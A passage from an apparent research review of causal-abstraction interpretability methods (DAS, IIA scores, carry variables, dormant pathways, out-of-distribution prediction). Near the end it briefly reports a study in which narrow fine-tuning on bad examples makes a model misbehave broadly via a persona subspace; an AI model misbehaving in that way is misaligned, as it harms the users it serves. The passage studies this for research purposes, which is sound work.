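| Llama-3.1, carry | 54 (65) | 53 (65) | not entered |

The improvement on cities is large. For the country, the margin over doing nothing grows from 8 points to 20, so the low DAS score was at least partly due to the method rather than the network. A baseline score is therefore not a reliable measure of how well a network separates two concepts.

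The table shows clear gains only on RAVEL in one model, which does not support Arad and colleagues' claim of significant gains "across tasks and models". Gains on the colour questions range from zero to four points on a test set of at most 50 questions, and the score on the carry fell by one point. The team entered nothing for Gemma-2, the science questions or the sentences.

The source of the gains is also unclear. The two methods score almost the same on RAVEL, so the additional network contributes little there. The DAS scores are identical to those in the original paper, which came from a non-exhaustive search for good settings, so better tuning might explain some of the difference. Arad and colleagues call for more controls, because a non-linear featurizer might learn to compute the variable itself, the problem that *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* raises.

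### Regions instead of directions

An unsupervised method in *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) came close to DAS on part of the benchmark. The method divides the space of activations into regions and describes each activation by the centre of its region and its offset from that centre along a few directions specific to the region. It then uses DBM to choose which centres and directions to swap, as MIB does for SAE features.

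Their DAS figures are close to MIB's best-layer scores, so those scores, rather than the averages, are the right comparison for the new results. On the continent attribute, the method scored 85.7% in Gemma-2 and 81.6% in Llama-3.1, slightly above DAS at 84.2% and 81.1%. In Llama-3.1, it was within two points of DAS on language and country. It beat SAE features on all three attributes in both models, by 4 to 14 points.

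It did worse on the position of the right choice in the colour questions, scoring 80.2% in Gemma-2 and 70.5% in Llama-3.1, while DAS scored about 92% in both. When Shafran and colleagues swapped only the centres of regions in Gemma-2, the scores for cities hardly changed, but the score for position fell from 80% to 39%, not far above the 33% for features with no influence. This suggests that the method may have done worse on position because cities on the same continent occupy their own regions, while the position of a choice is a finer difference within a region.

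These results weaken the idea that only supervision can find such variables. SAEs may have done poorly because they assume that concepts are single directions that apply everywhere in the space. But Shafran and colleagues probably gave their method an advantage by training it on MIB's training inputs, while the SAEs came already trained from public collections. Their reported scores are also from the validation data, not the hidden test set. Another 2026 paper, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, uses MIB only for finding circuits. Neither paper reports a score for the carry variable.

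### The missing carry

Half of the addition pairs are random and half always require the answer to change, so features with no influence score about 25% overall. In Gemma-2, the five methods average between 29% and 33%, which Mueller and colleagues describe as chance level. In Llama-3.1, DAS averages 54% and reaches 65% in its best layer.

These scores for Llama-3.1 are less promising than they look. In one of the pairs that require a change, the base input is 17 + 75, which is 92, and the counterfactual input is 11 + 71, which is 82. Only the first sum has a carry, so swapping the carry in the high-level model changes 92 to 82. But 82 is also the ordinary answer to the counterfactual input, so features that hold the finished answer, or just its tens digit, would pass this test even if the model had no carry variable. Such features would score close to 100% on pairs like this and very low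 on random pairs, or about 50% overall.

On the pairs that require a change, Mueller and colleagues found that a signal for the carry seemed to appear at the last token in the middle layers of Llama-3.1, but they think it is probably the tens digit of the answer. When they used random pairs, in which the answer doesn't reveal the carry, they saw "a total failure". The best layer's score of 65% is compatible with this. It could come from 80% on the pairs that require a change and 50% on the random pairs, and features with no influence also score 50% on random pairs.

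The remaining explanations are that the networks have no carry variable or that they store it in a form a rotation can't isolate. Mueller and colleagues give the example of the "onion" representation, which Csordás and colleagues found in small recurrent networks. Those networks distinguish the items in a sequence by the size of the activations rather than their direction, so no subspace contains one item without the others.

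*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2025) gives some support to the first explanation. It traces arithmetic in several language models, including Llama-3 8B, to individual neurons. Many of these neurons each follow a simple rule, such as favouring a set of possible answers when one of the numbers falls within a certain range. No single rule is enough to solve a problem, but together the rules account for most of the models' correct answers.

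A network can combine rough rules to get the tens digit right without carrying. Suppose one group of neurons indicates that 17 + 25 is between 38 and 47, and another indicates that the answer ends in 2. Only 42 fits both. The network would have added correctly without representing whether the ones digits sum to more than nine, so there would be no carry variable for DAS to find.

Llama-3.1 also needs a carry less than a schoolchild adding digit by digit does, because it reads and writes a number like 42 as a single token. Gemma-2 writes one digit at a time, starting with the tens digit, so it has to take the ones digits into account before it writes anything. A carry therefore seems most likely in Gemma-2, but its low scores are hard to interpret because it gets a third of the additions wrong.

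The second explanation remains possible. The heuristics account for most but not all of the correct answers, and several neurons with simple rules could jointly encode something close to a carry. The orthogonal method's score of 53% is slight evidence against a carry that a mild non-linearity would reveal, but the more flexible method wasn't tried on this task. A third possibility is that the carry is somewhere else, since Mueller and colleagues looked only in the residual stream, at the last token of the prompt and the last token of the second number. They also fixed the DAS subspace at 16 dimensions.

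The better explanation for Llama-3.1 seems to be that it has no single carry variable, mainly because there is independent evidence for another mechanism. A more flexible alignment map would not settle the question by itself, since the map might score highly by computing the carry itself.

A more informative test would give the rival account its own high-level model, with one variable for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit. With 17 + 25 as the base input and 30 + 49 as the counterfactual input, swapping only the last digit changes the 2 to a 9. The schoolbook method keeps the tens digit and predicts 49. If the rough size is still "between 38 and 47", the rival model predicts 39, the only number in that range that ends in 9.

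## Control experiments that question high causal abstraction scores

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, by Denis Sutter, Julian Minder and colleagues, shows that a flexible alignment map can easily supply a variable, such as the carry, that the network lacks. They prove that an unrestricted map can match almost any network to any algorithm for the same task. They also trained non-linear maps on networks with random weights and still got high IIA scores.

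Most studies use linear maps, which are much less flexible than nonlinear ones, but these can also score highly on variables that the network doesn't use. The choice of test pairs can raise scores further.

### Why an unrestricted map can match any algorithm

The theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as texts and digital images can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
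- At every layer, each possible answer has some setting of the activations that makes the network give it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Most of these assumptions are mild. Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost surely satisfy the second, ignoring rounding. They also test 1.28 million inputs to a small trained network and find no two with the same activations. The third can fail in language models with large vocabularies, but earlier work suggests that such models can still produce nearly every word.

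Under these assumptions, there is an alignment map with an IIA of 100% for any algorithm that solves the task. The swap between 17 + 25 and 30 + 47 shows how the proof builds one:

1. Each input has its own distinct activations. Let the map rewrite them as a list in which every single entry identifies the whole input. The entry assigned to the carry then identifies the sum 30 + 47, so its carry of 0 can be worked out from that entry.
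2. Swap that entry into the list for 17 + 25. One entry now identifies 30 + 47, while the others identify 17 + 25. No ordinary input produces this mixture.
3. Undo the map so that the network can finish its run. Since the mixture never occurs on ordinary inputs, we can choose which activations it turns into. Choose some that make the rest of the network output 32, as the schoolbook method requires.
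4. Do the same for every other mixture. Each answer has more than enough suitable activations for every mixture to get its own, so the map stays reversible.

The map encodes the answer for every possible swap, so the network only has to output that answer and doesn't need to compute a carry. The same construction would work for any other procedure that adds correctly.

The proof doesn't show that training would find such a map, or that a trained map would work on new inputs. Sutter, Minder and colleagues describe the map in the proof as a form of extreme overfitting. It takes experiments to find out whether trained maps overfit in a similar way.

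### High scores in networks with random weights

Their first experiments used the equality task from the original DAS study and a network with three layers of 16 units. They compared whole neurons, linear maps like those in DAS, and a reversible neural network with up to ten layers. They trained the maps on 1.28 million interventions and tested them on 10,000 others.

With linear maps, the score for the two equality variables fell sharply by the third layer, as in the original study. With the non-linear map, the score was nearly perfect in every layer. The original result therefore shows where a linear map can find the variables, but the later layers still contain enough information for a more flexible map to find them.

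They then applied the maps to the first layer of a network with random weights. The most complex map reached an IIA of over 80% in the best of five runs, compared with about 50% for guessing. This network cannot do the task, so it violates the theorem's last assumption. But nearly all the tests mix two different inputs, and in those tests the map can supply the answer.

One wrong hypothesis, about the identity of the first object, did fail. Its score stayed near 50% in the trained network, even with the non-linear map. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained the map on only 1,000 interventions, it fitted more than 99% of them, but on the full training set it never fitted more than 55%. The map was probably too small to learn such a complicated function, and a larger one might have made this hypothesis succeed too.

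The second set of experiments used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name, here Juana. The high-level model has one variable, which represents whether the two names appear in the same order both times. Sutter, Minder and colleagues looked for this variable in the middle layer and let it occupy half of that layer's dimensions.

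The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000. An eight-layer non-linear map had nearly perfect IIA throughout training, including before the first step. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training progressed. The linear map's score roughly followed the model's accuracy and approached 100% only at the end. The two smallest models never learned the task, but non-linear maps could align the algorithm with them too.

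The training and test data in these experiments shared names but no sentences. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested with names that were not in the training data, the non-linear map no longer worked on the random network. On the trained network, it still worked perfectly, and the linear map still scored fairly well.

Testing on new names therefore exposed the false alignment in Pythia. New objects did not expose the one in the equality task, where the objects are random lists of numbers. Almost all the test objects were new, and the random network still scored over 80%. The map had presumably learned to compare objects, which works for any object. Testing on new inputs can expose a map that has memorised answers, but not one that has learned to do the task.

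### The choice between linear and unrestricted maps

A linear map has much less capacity to store the answers itself, but it can miss real variables. It would fail on the "onion" representation in small recurrent networks. Other studies have found that language models place the days of the week on a circle. The circle is less of a problem for a linear map, because it lies in a plane that a rotation can isolate.

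The dilemma in the paper's title is that researchers may miss variables the network has if they use only linear maps, but may find variables it doesn't have if they allow any map. No principle determines how flexible a map should be. Researchers had the same debate about probes, and they tried measuring a probe's complexity and testing it on arbitrary labels, but never settled the debate.

In the Pythia experiments, the scores for linear maps rose as the model learned the task, which suggests that the scores reflected something the model had learned. Sutter, Minder and colleagues share this intuition but say they cannot justify it formally. They also found that the linear scores sometimes exceeded the model's own accuracy, so even a linear map may do part of the task itself.

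The scores are more informative if researchers report them for a series of maps, from simple to complex. For Pythia, the complexity needed for a perfect score fell during training. If a simple map is enough to find a variable in the trained network but the random network requires a complex one, training has probably made the variable easier to use. This would not prove that the trained network uses the variable.

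### A dormant pathway in two dimensions

An earlier dispute concerned ordinary linear subspaces. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2024), Makelov, Lange and colleagues argued that changing a subspace can create an "interpretability illusion", in which the change affects the output by activating a parallel pathway, even though the subspace does not directly control the feature it seems to represent.

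A made-up network with two activations, *a* and *b*, shows how this can happen. Suppose *a* is −1 when the subject of a sentence is singular and 1 when it is plural, but no later part of the network reads *a*. The other activation, *b*, is 0 on every ordinary input. Later parts do read *b*, but since it never varies, it plays no role in ordinary answers. This is the dormant pathway. The network actually chooses the verb with a third number, *r*, stored elsewhere, which is also −1 for singular and 1 for plural. Its output is

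output = *r* + 3*b*,

and it writes "is" if the output is negative and "are" if it is positive.

Take a singular base sentence and a plural counterfactual sentence. The activations (*a*, *b*) are (−1, 0) on the first and (1, 0) on the second, so the difference is (2, 0). If we swap only the diagonal direction, we add the part of this difference that lies along the diagonal, which is (1, 1). The new activations are (0, 1), and the verb changes:

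| What we swap | New (*a*, *b*) | Output | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | −1 | is |
| *a* only | (1, 0) | −1 | is |
| *b* only | (−1, 0) | −1 | is |
| Both *a* and *b* | (1, 0) | −1 | is |
| The diagonal direction | (0, 1) | 2 | are |

Swapping along the diagonal also works from plural to singular, and changes nothing when the two sentences have the same grammatical number. DAS could therefore find a one-dimensional subspace with an IIA of 100%. But *a* has no effect on the verb, and *b* carries no information about the subject. Only the swap connects them, by putting the network into a state that no ordinary sentence produces.

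It is a warning sign if swapping both activations has no effect, even though together they contain the diagonal. CausalGym reports a similar case in its smallest model, for the choice between "ever" and "never".

Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024. According to *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, they argued that these illusions depend on the definition of causality and may be artefacts of particular ways of evaluating subspaces rather than a fundamental flaw. Atticus Geiger was also an author of the original paper.

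The reply's point about definitions is fair. The diagonal causes the verb in the sense that changing it changes the verb, but not in the sense that it helps produce the verb when nobody intervenes. An IIA score supports only the first claim. Researchers usually want to explain how the network ordinarily works, which requires the second, so they still need to check for dormant pathways.

### Test sets that reward doing nothing

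Even with a good alignment map, the choice of test pairs can make a score misleading. Suppose that in 900 of 1,000 pairs the swap should leave the answer unchanged. A method that finds nothing, and whose swaps therefore never change the answer, scores 90%. It outscores a method that is right 85% of the time on both kinds of pair.

In *PLOT*, Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) criticise earlier work for mixing the two kinds of pair. They give each variable a sensitivity score for pairs in which its value changes and an invariance score for pairs in which it stays the same. In the example, the method that finds nothing would score 0% on sensitivity and 100% on invariance, which makes the failure obvious.

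Their main contribution is a faster way to search. For each high-level variable, they record how swapping it changes the high-level model's output over many pairs. They do the same for each candidate place in the network, such as a neuron or a layer. An optimal transport algorithm, which finds the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another, then matches variables to places with similar effects. A second set of pairs determines how many places to change and how strongly, and a third is for testing. The method can either replace DAS or tell DAS where to search:

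| Task and network | Full DAS | PLOT alone | DAS guided by PLOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality, small three-layer network | 99.7% in 184 seconds | 99.3% in 4 seconds | not reported |
| Four-bit addition, small recurrent network | 99.1% in 55 seconds | 93.6% in 20 seconds | 99.1% in 15 seconds |
| Multiple-choice colour questions, Gemma-2 | 89.6% in 510 minutes | 86.1% in 68 minutes | 87.5% in 25 minutes |

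On the equality task, PLOT's sensitivity and invariance scores were all about 99%, so its high average reflects high scores on both kinds of pair.

The addition network reads two binary numbers one pair of digits at a time and passes only a list of 16 numbers from each step to the next. That list must contain something equivalent to a carry, and DAS found all three carries that the researchers looked for. Because DAS can find a carry where one has to exist, its failure to find one in Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 is somewhat more informative. But those models are far larger and could store a carry in a different form.

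PLOT avoids the freedom of a trained rotation, but it can adjust the strength of the change and so push an activation beyond its value on the counterfactual input. Pushing it that far is no longer a strict interchange intervention, and it may put the network in an unusual state.

Separate scores also don't expose every false variable. Features that hold the finished answer can pass a sensitivity test, as they would on MIB's pair 17 + 75 and 11 + 71, where the answer predicted after a swap is the other sum's ordinary answer. Only pairs whose predicted answer differs from both ordinary answers can rule these features out.

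### IIA compares outputs and ignores the mechanism

Muratore and Mathis (2026) point out in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* that DAS requires a researcher to write a complete algorithm for the task, but IIA uses only the answers that the algorithm gives after each swap. Two algorithms that give the same answers therefore get the same score, however differently they work inside.

They therefore ask researchers to specify only what the test uses. Their "semantic program" consists of a list of the answers that the variable can produce and a rule for which answer a swap should produce. The list would be 42 and 32 for the carry in 17 + 25, and the labels in order for a multiple-choice question.

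In one of their examples, a question about the colour of coconuts has the answer labels X, C, P and A, and the right choice is the second, C. Suppose the network gives C a probability of 0.70 and each of the other labels 0.05. The four probabilities add up to 0.85, and C accounts for 82% of that total. The network therefore favours the second position, and we can measure this without knowing the right answer.

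Suppose the network chooses the fourth position on a counterfactual question with the labels K, B, Q and D. Under the rule, a swap should transfer this choice of position to the coconut question, so the network should answer A. Muratore and Mathis train a linear subspace to produce this change. Because the targets come from the network's own answers, they don't have to discard questions it gets wrong, unlike Mueller and colleagues.

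On MIB's tasks, this performed about as well as supervised alignment with the same amount of data and training. On science questions, it predicted the network's own answers, including wrong ones, better than a subspace trained on the correct answers. A subspace trained on correct answers may describe how the task should be done instead of how the network does it.

The method also lets a researcher request an answer directly, without a counterfactual prompt. In a version trained for both purposes, the network gave the requested answer in 94.8% of new cases. This is evidence that the method can control the answer, but the dormant pathway shows that a method can do this without finding the variable that normally produces the answer.

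Semantic programs show how little of the algorithm a single IIA score tests, but they don't test the rest. Researchers can test more of it by intervening on several variables together, or at different stages of the computation. The study of beliefs in Llama did this by freezing some activations while swapping others. The predicted change depended on how the steps fit together, so the prediction's success was evidence about the mechanism as well as the final variable.

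### Error margins for scores

An IIA is an average over a sample of tests, so it needs an error margin. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) first requires researchers to state which inputs and interventions the score is meant to cover. A network may match a high-level model when each variable has a 10% chance of being swapped but not when the chance is 50%, so a score measured at one rate may not hold at the other.

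If researchers fix the number of tests, *n*, in advance, a standard bound gives a 95% margin of

√(ln 40 / 2*n*).

The margin is about 4 percentage points in either direction with 1,000 tests, and about 19 with 50 tests, the size of MIB's colour test sets. A margin of one point requires about 18,400 tests. The bound is conservative, and exact methods for yes-or-no results give narrower margins, especially for scores near 100%.

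This bound is not valid if researchers check the results as they arrive and stop when the score looks good. The score fluctuates, so someone who checks often enough may stop when it happens to be high. Asiaee uses confidence sequences, which are ranges that remain valid however often researchers check. In the simplest version, the margin after 1,000 tests is about 9 points instead of 4. Another version adapts to how much the results vary and needs 10 to 30 times fewer tests in Asiaee's experiments.

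Researchers also change which tests they run, for example by looking for more failures like those they have already found. This helps them find problems but biases the average score. Suppose the network passes 60% of tests in which the carry changes and 100% of the others, and the claim covers equal numbers of each. The true score is 80%. If the carry changes in 80% of the tests the researcher runs, the unweighted average falls to 68%.

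The solution is to weight each test by how often the original claim would include it, divided by how often the researcher ran it. Here the weights are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for tests in which the carry changes and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for the others. The corrected score is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.625 + 0.2 × 1 × 2.5 = 80%. Asiaee keeps some of the original sampling in the mixture so that no weight can become too large.

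Asiaee tried the framework on simplified models of networks that recognise handwritten digits and on GPT-2 Small circuits that complete sentences with a name. The framework could certify some high scores, but some apparent differences between methods had no statistical support.

An interpretation can be invalid even when the score's error margin is valid. Enough tests could certify a score near 100% for the random Pythia network. The score would correctly show that the map and network together match the algorithm, even though the network has not learned the task.

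### How well the defences work

A defender of causal abstraction can respond to the random-network results by restricting the alignment map, testing on held-out inputs, or comparing the score with that of a random network. Researchers already use all three checks.

Restricting the map to linear functions blocks the construction in the theorem. Muratore and Mathis do this because they think a non-linear map makes a successful alignment weaker evidence. The shared task's new methods instead added non-linear steps to training. However, linear maps can still produce misleading alignments. The dormant pathway is linear, DAS could swap "dog" and "give" in CausalGym, and a linear search found apparent alignments in a LLaMA model with random weights. The restriction also makes every result depend on the assumption that the network stores the variable linearly.

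Held-out inputs are more useful the more they differ from the training data. Testing on new names exposed the false alignment in Pythia after testing on new sentences had not, and testing on changed prompts exposed the one in the random LLaMA model. The equality task is an exception, because a flexible map can learn a general rule that also holds on new inputs. Held-out tests are therefore strongest when the map is also too simple to do the task itself.

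A random network's score directly estimates how much the search can achieve without any learned mechanism. But subtracting it from the trained network's score does not isolate how much of that score comes from learning. In the smallest Pythia models, non-linear maps worked better before training than after it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues suggest that training may have left the activations pointing in similar directions, which would make the information harder for the map to use. A trained network that cannot do the task is a useful second comparison, because its activations resemble a successful network's more than a random network's do.

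None of these defences guarantees a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that several algorithms can align with the same network and that one algorithm can align with several subspaces of that network. A researcher who tests only one algorithm and gets a high score doesn't know how well other algorithms would score.

### Controls for a credible IIA result

Each of these controls addresses a different way to get a high score without finding a variable that the network uses:

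| Control | False result it can expose |
|---|---|
| Report sensitivity and invariance separately | Features that do nothing |
| Include pairs whose predicted answer differs from both ordinary answers | Features that copy the finished answer |
| Check that other attributes stay the same | A swap that replaces too much |
| Search for arbitrary answers and rival algorithms in the same network | A search that can make almost any hypothesis succeed |
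| Repeat the search in a random network and in a trained network that fails the task | An alignment map that does the task itself |
| Change names, wording and format without retraining the map | A map that has memorised its training data |
| Report scores for simple and complex maps | A result that depends on a very flexible map |
| Swap larger spaces that contain the subspace | A dormant pathway |
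| Choose the layer on separate data and use an error margin that allows for repeated checks | A lucky sample or a lucky layer |

The controls differ in how decisive they are. If features that do nothing would get the same score, the score is no evidence for the abstraction. A high score in a random network is less damaging if the alignment found there fails on new wording and the trained network's alignment still works. If swapping a larger space has no effect, that is only a warning, because the extra dimensions might contain something that cancels the effect of a real variable.

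No study described so far combines all of these controls. The Alpaca study used rival algorithms, random baselines and changed prompts, so its boundary variable is hard to explain as a product of the search alone. In the belief study and in MIB's tests of the position of the right choice, some swaps produced answers that were wrong for both inputs, which supports those results in a different way. However, MIB lacks an arbitrary-answer control.

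## Whether localized causal variables predict behaviour on new inputs

Most scores so far come from test inputs much like those researchers used to find the variable. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) points out that a network might have the variable only on that narrow set of inputs, and testing on more inputs of the same kind would not reveal this. According to *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025), the formal definitions of exact abstraction assume a fixed environment, so they don't establish what happens when the inputs change.

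Predicting behaviour on new kinds of input is a harder test than fitting the results of swaps between inputs. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a subspace to give the expected outputs under these swaps, so a high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is partly a result of that training. But DAS doesn't train the subspace to distinguish the network's right answers from its wrong ones on prompts full of typing errors. If the subspace still distinguishes them, overfitting is an unlikely explanation.

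### Five tasks with known variables

Huang and colleagues ran such a test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They took a high-level model for each of five tasks from earlier research and used DAS to locate its main variables. Then they changed the prompts in ways that left the task the same but made the network less accurate:

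| Task | Variable | Changes to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Find the name that appears only once in a sentence | Whether the answer is the first or second name | Chinese names; new wording |
| Judge whether a price is within a range | Whether it is above the lower limit; whether it is below the upper one | Another currency symbol; typing errors |
| Give a city's country | The country | Labels in another language; unusual example cities |
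| Answer multiple-choice exam questions | The position of the chosen answer | New option labels; a misleading extra option |
| Obey an instruction not to discuss Harry Potter | Whether to refuse | Longer passages; new wording |

The aim was to predict whether the network would answer each prompt correctly. On ordinary prompts, the network's accuracy ranged from 65% on the exam questions to 98% on the names. Changing the prompts lowered it by 1 to 27 percentage points.

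### From one prompt to a prediction

The most successful method was counterfactual simulation, which performs interchange interventions with the new prompt as the counterfactual input. Suppose the prompt asks for the name that appears only once in a sentence about two Chinese poets. Li Bai and Du Fu are working at an office, and Li Bai decides to give a book to someone. The names are in Chinese characters, and the network answers "Du Fu". The prediction then takes five steps:

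1. Work out the value that the position variable should have. Du Fu is the second name, so it should be "second".
2. Run the network on the prompt and record the values in the position subspace where "Li Bai" appears for the second time, in one of layers 9 to 12.
3. Choose an ordinary prompt that the network answers correctly, such as one in which Mary and John are working at a shop and John gives something away. The answer is "Mary", the first name.
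4. Run the network on this prompt with the recorded values swapped in. If they represent "second", the answer should change to "John".
5. Repeat with other correctly answered prompts. The average success is the score for the original answer.

If nine of ten swaps give the expected name, the score is 0.9, and "Du Fu" is probably correct. If only five do, the network probably did not compute the position in its usual way, and its answer is more likely to be wrong.

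Huang and colleagues allow step 1 to use either the prompt or the network's own answer. Anyone who works out the position from the prompt already knows the right name and could check the answer directly, so the prompt version tests the variable but is not a practical way to catch errors.

The second method, value probing, trains a linear classifier to read the variable's value from its subspace. If the activations for a new prompt fall between those for "first" and "second", the classifier has low confidence, and the method predicts an error. Value probing takes less compute than the first method because it doesn't need extra runs of the network for the swaps.

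### Scores on ordinary and changed prompts

One baseline was the network's confidence, the probability it assigned to its own answer. Another was a probe trained to separate right answers from wrong ones. Unlike counterfactual simulation and value probing, this probe needs examples of wrong answers for training.

Each test set contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The score is the AUROC, here the chance that a right answer ranks above a wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. The table shows the better of two versions of simulation and the best of four versions of the confidence score:

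| Task and prompts | Confidence | Probe at the last token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, ordinary | 0.94 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Names, in Chinese | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Prices, ordinary | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Prices, another currency symbol | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Countries, ordinary | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Countries, unusual example cities | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Exam questions, ordinary | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
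| Exam questions, misleading option | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Harry Potter, ordinary | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Harry Potter, new wording | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

The probe was sometimes the best method on ordinary prompts, but its scores on prices and Harry Potter fell by about 0.3 when the prompts changed. Simulation held up much better. Huang and colleagues report that it was the best method for eight of the ten changes, although its lead on the reworded Harry Potter prompts is smaller than the variation between runs.

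Simulation differs from the baselines in its procedure as well as its features, so its lead doesn't show that causal variables are better features. A fairer comparison applies the same kind of probe separately to the causal variables and to the parts of the activations that the high-level model treats as irrelevant. The AUROC averaged over the ten changes is 0.78 for the causal variables and 0.68 for the other parts. The causal variables did better on seven of the ten changes, but clearly worse on the reworded name prompts, at 0.67 against 0.75.

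The changes Huang and colleagues tested also favoured the causal methods, because they were selected for noticeably lowering accuracy. In the country task, the prompt's example cities came from different countries. With Vietnamese cities, the network's accuracy was 89%, and confidence and simulation both scored 0.93. With cities in Suriname, accuracy was 72%, and confidence fell to 0.74 while simulation stayed at 0.93. The causal variable was therefore most useful where the network had become unreliable. Confidence can also remain a good predictor after a change, as on longer Harry Potter passages, where it scored 0.93 and value probing scored 0.85.

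Features with higher IIA usually predicted correctness better, but this relationship disappeared as IIA approached 100%. Some early-layer features had strong causal effects but predicted correctness poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the network computes these features easily whether or not it goes on to make a mistake. Predictive success can therefore help researchers choose between two alignments with the same IIA.

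Earlier studies had already proposed and tested all five high-level models, so the results show that knowing a mechanism is useful, but they don't show that prediction would help anyone discover an unknown one. The exam questions give some indication of what happens when researchers know less, because their high-level model describes only the multiple-choice format, which law and algebra questions share. On ordinary prompts for these questions, simulation did slightly worse than confidence.

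### Predictors that the network does not use

A good predictor of errors need not be part of the mechanism that produces the answer. In the made-up network with a dormant pathway, the activation *a* records whether the subject is plural, but only *r* normally affects the verb. Suppose that on some new kind of sentence *r* is often wrong while *a* stays right. Swapping the diagonal direction would produce the verb that matches *a*. Whenever that verb differed from the network's own, counterfactual simulation would correctly predict an error, even though the network never uses *a* to choose a verb.

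The method can also miss errors that do pass through the variable. If the network wrongly represents a Ugandan city as Kenyan and answers "Kenya", the swap will produce "Kenya" too, and simulation will give the wrong answer a high score. The method's AUROC of 0.93 on the country task suggests that most errors there were of another kind.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, found that the features that predict a trained network's behaviour are not always the ones it causally uses. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Two rules fitted the training data perfectly: the string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, or the brackets are properly nested. The string "())(" separates the rules because it has equal numbers of each bracket but is not properly nested.

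Li and colleagues examined attention heads while the networks processed ordinary strings. Some heads treated a position differently if more brackets had closed than opened by that point, which is a sign of bad nesting. Networks with such a head usually followed the nesting rule on the new strings, so how the heads behaved on ordinary inputs predicted how the networks would handle a different kind of input.

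They then forced every head to spread its attention evenly. If the heads were helping the network apply the nesting rule, this should have weakened its use of the rule. That happened in networks whose heads consistently attended to the badly nested positions. But in networks with a second type of head, whose preference depended on how the string ended, use of the rule became stronger. These heads had been weakening the network's use of the rule, even though their presence predicted that the network would apply it.

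The intervention lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on the new strings. The two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). If removing a component changes nothing on familiar inputs, that is therefore poor evidence that the component doesn't matter on other inputs.

This result means that successful prediction can't replace a causal test, but it doesn't contradict Huang and colleagues. They predicted which of a single network's answers were right, whereas Li and colleagues predicted which rule each of many networks would follow. Forcing attention to be even is also a cruder change than an interchange intervention.

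### Longer lists and new entities

Alignments have often failed on inputs beyond the original ones. The position hypothesis, for example, failed in the middle of long lists of groups. *Mixing Mechanisms* then combined position with the other two mechanisms in a new high-level model, whose predicted next-word probabilities agreed 95% with the network's. This model also worked on new inputs that were much longer and had ordinary text between the groups.

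*Bucketing the Good Apples* tries to predict where a hypothesis will hold. For lists of ten groups in Gemma-2, a classifier learned to predict that the position hypothesis would hold only when the question was about one of the first three groups or the last. IIA was 90% on the new prompts this classifier selected, and 98% on those selected by a classifier that used SAE features instead. A partly correct hypothesis can therefore be useful if researchers know where it holds, though these new prompts were of the same general kind as the old ones.

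In the same study, multi-task DAS reached an IIA of only 14.3% on held-out inputs for RAVEL's language attribute in Llama-3.1. IIA was about 98% for swaps between two English-speaking cities or two Spanish-speaking cities. But these swaps should leave the language unchanged, so swapping features that have no effect would also score well. Swaps between languages, which should change the output, mostly failed. The high scores within each language are therefore not evidence of a general language variable.

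*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) gives more positive evidence, reporting that a DAS subspace could be transferred from one type of mental space to another. Mental spaces are the separate situations a text can describe, such as the real world and what a character believes. The transfer would be unexpected if the subspace merely fitted its training examples. The study counts only the effect beyond what random subspaces and a simpler swap achieve.

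### Fine-tuning and steering

Fine-tuning (further training on new data) could move or remove a variable. The direct test would be to find an alignment before fine-tuning and apply it unchanged afterwards. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) instead trained separate alignments for the carry in four-digit addition on two versions of a model from different stages of its later training.

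The search used 1,024 training pairs and allowed subspaces of up to about half of the 4,096 dimensions. Even so, the chosen alignments achieved the intended swap in only 3.1% and 9.4% of the pairs used to select them, and neither worked reliably on held-out problems. Because the alignments had already failed on the selection pairs, these results are better read as another failure to find the carry, this time in a search of only four layers. They provide little evidence about whether a real variable survives fine-tuning.

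Steering changes a network's activations to produce a desired behaviour, often without a second input. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) uses it to study how training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave much more widely. Adding a particular subspace to the original model's activations produced the same broad misbehaviour, and larger additions produced more of it. Removing the subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced the number of question groups on which the model misbehaved from 58 of 83 to none.

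This is good evidence that the subspace can control behaviour on varied questions, and a dormant pathway doesn't as easily explain why the change could be prevented during training. But the subspace overlaps substantially with a direction for the model's ordinary assistant behaviour, with a cosine similarity of 0.565 (0 means unrelated and 1 means identical). Removing the subspace might therefore damage that behaviour generally, a limitation noted in the study. The experiment also doesn't test an algorithm with intermediate steps, as an interchange intervention would.

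Steering can also fail on new inputs. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which features that controlled behaviour on one dataset did not control it on another. To find out whether causal abstraction improves steering, researchers would have to compare a DAS variable with a simpler direction, such as the difference between average activations, on the same new prompts. None of the studies in this section makes that comparison.

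## Direct experimental tests of natural latents

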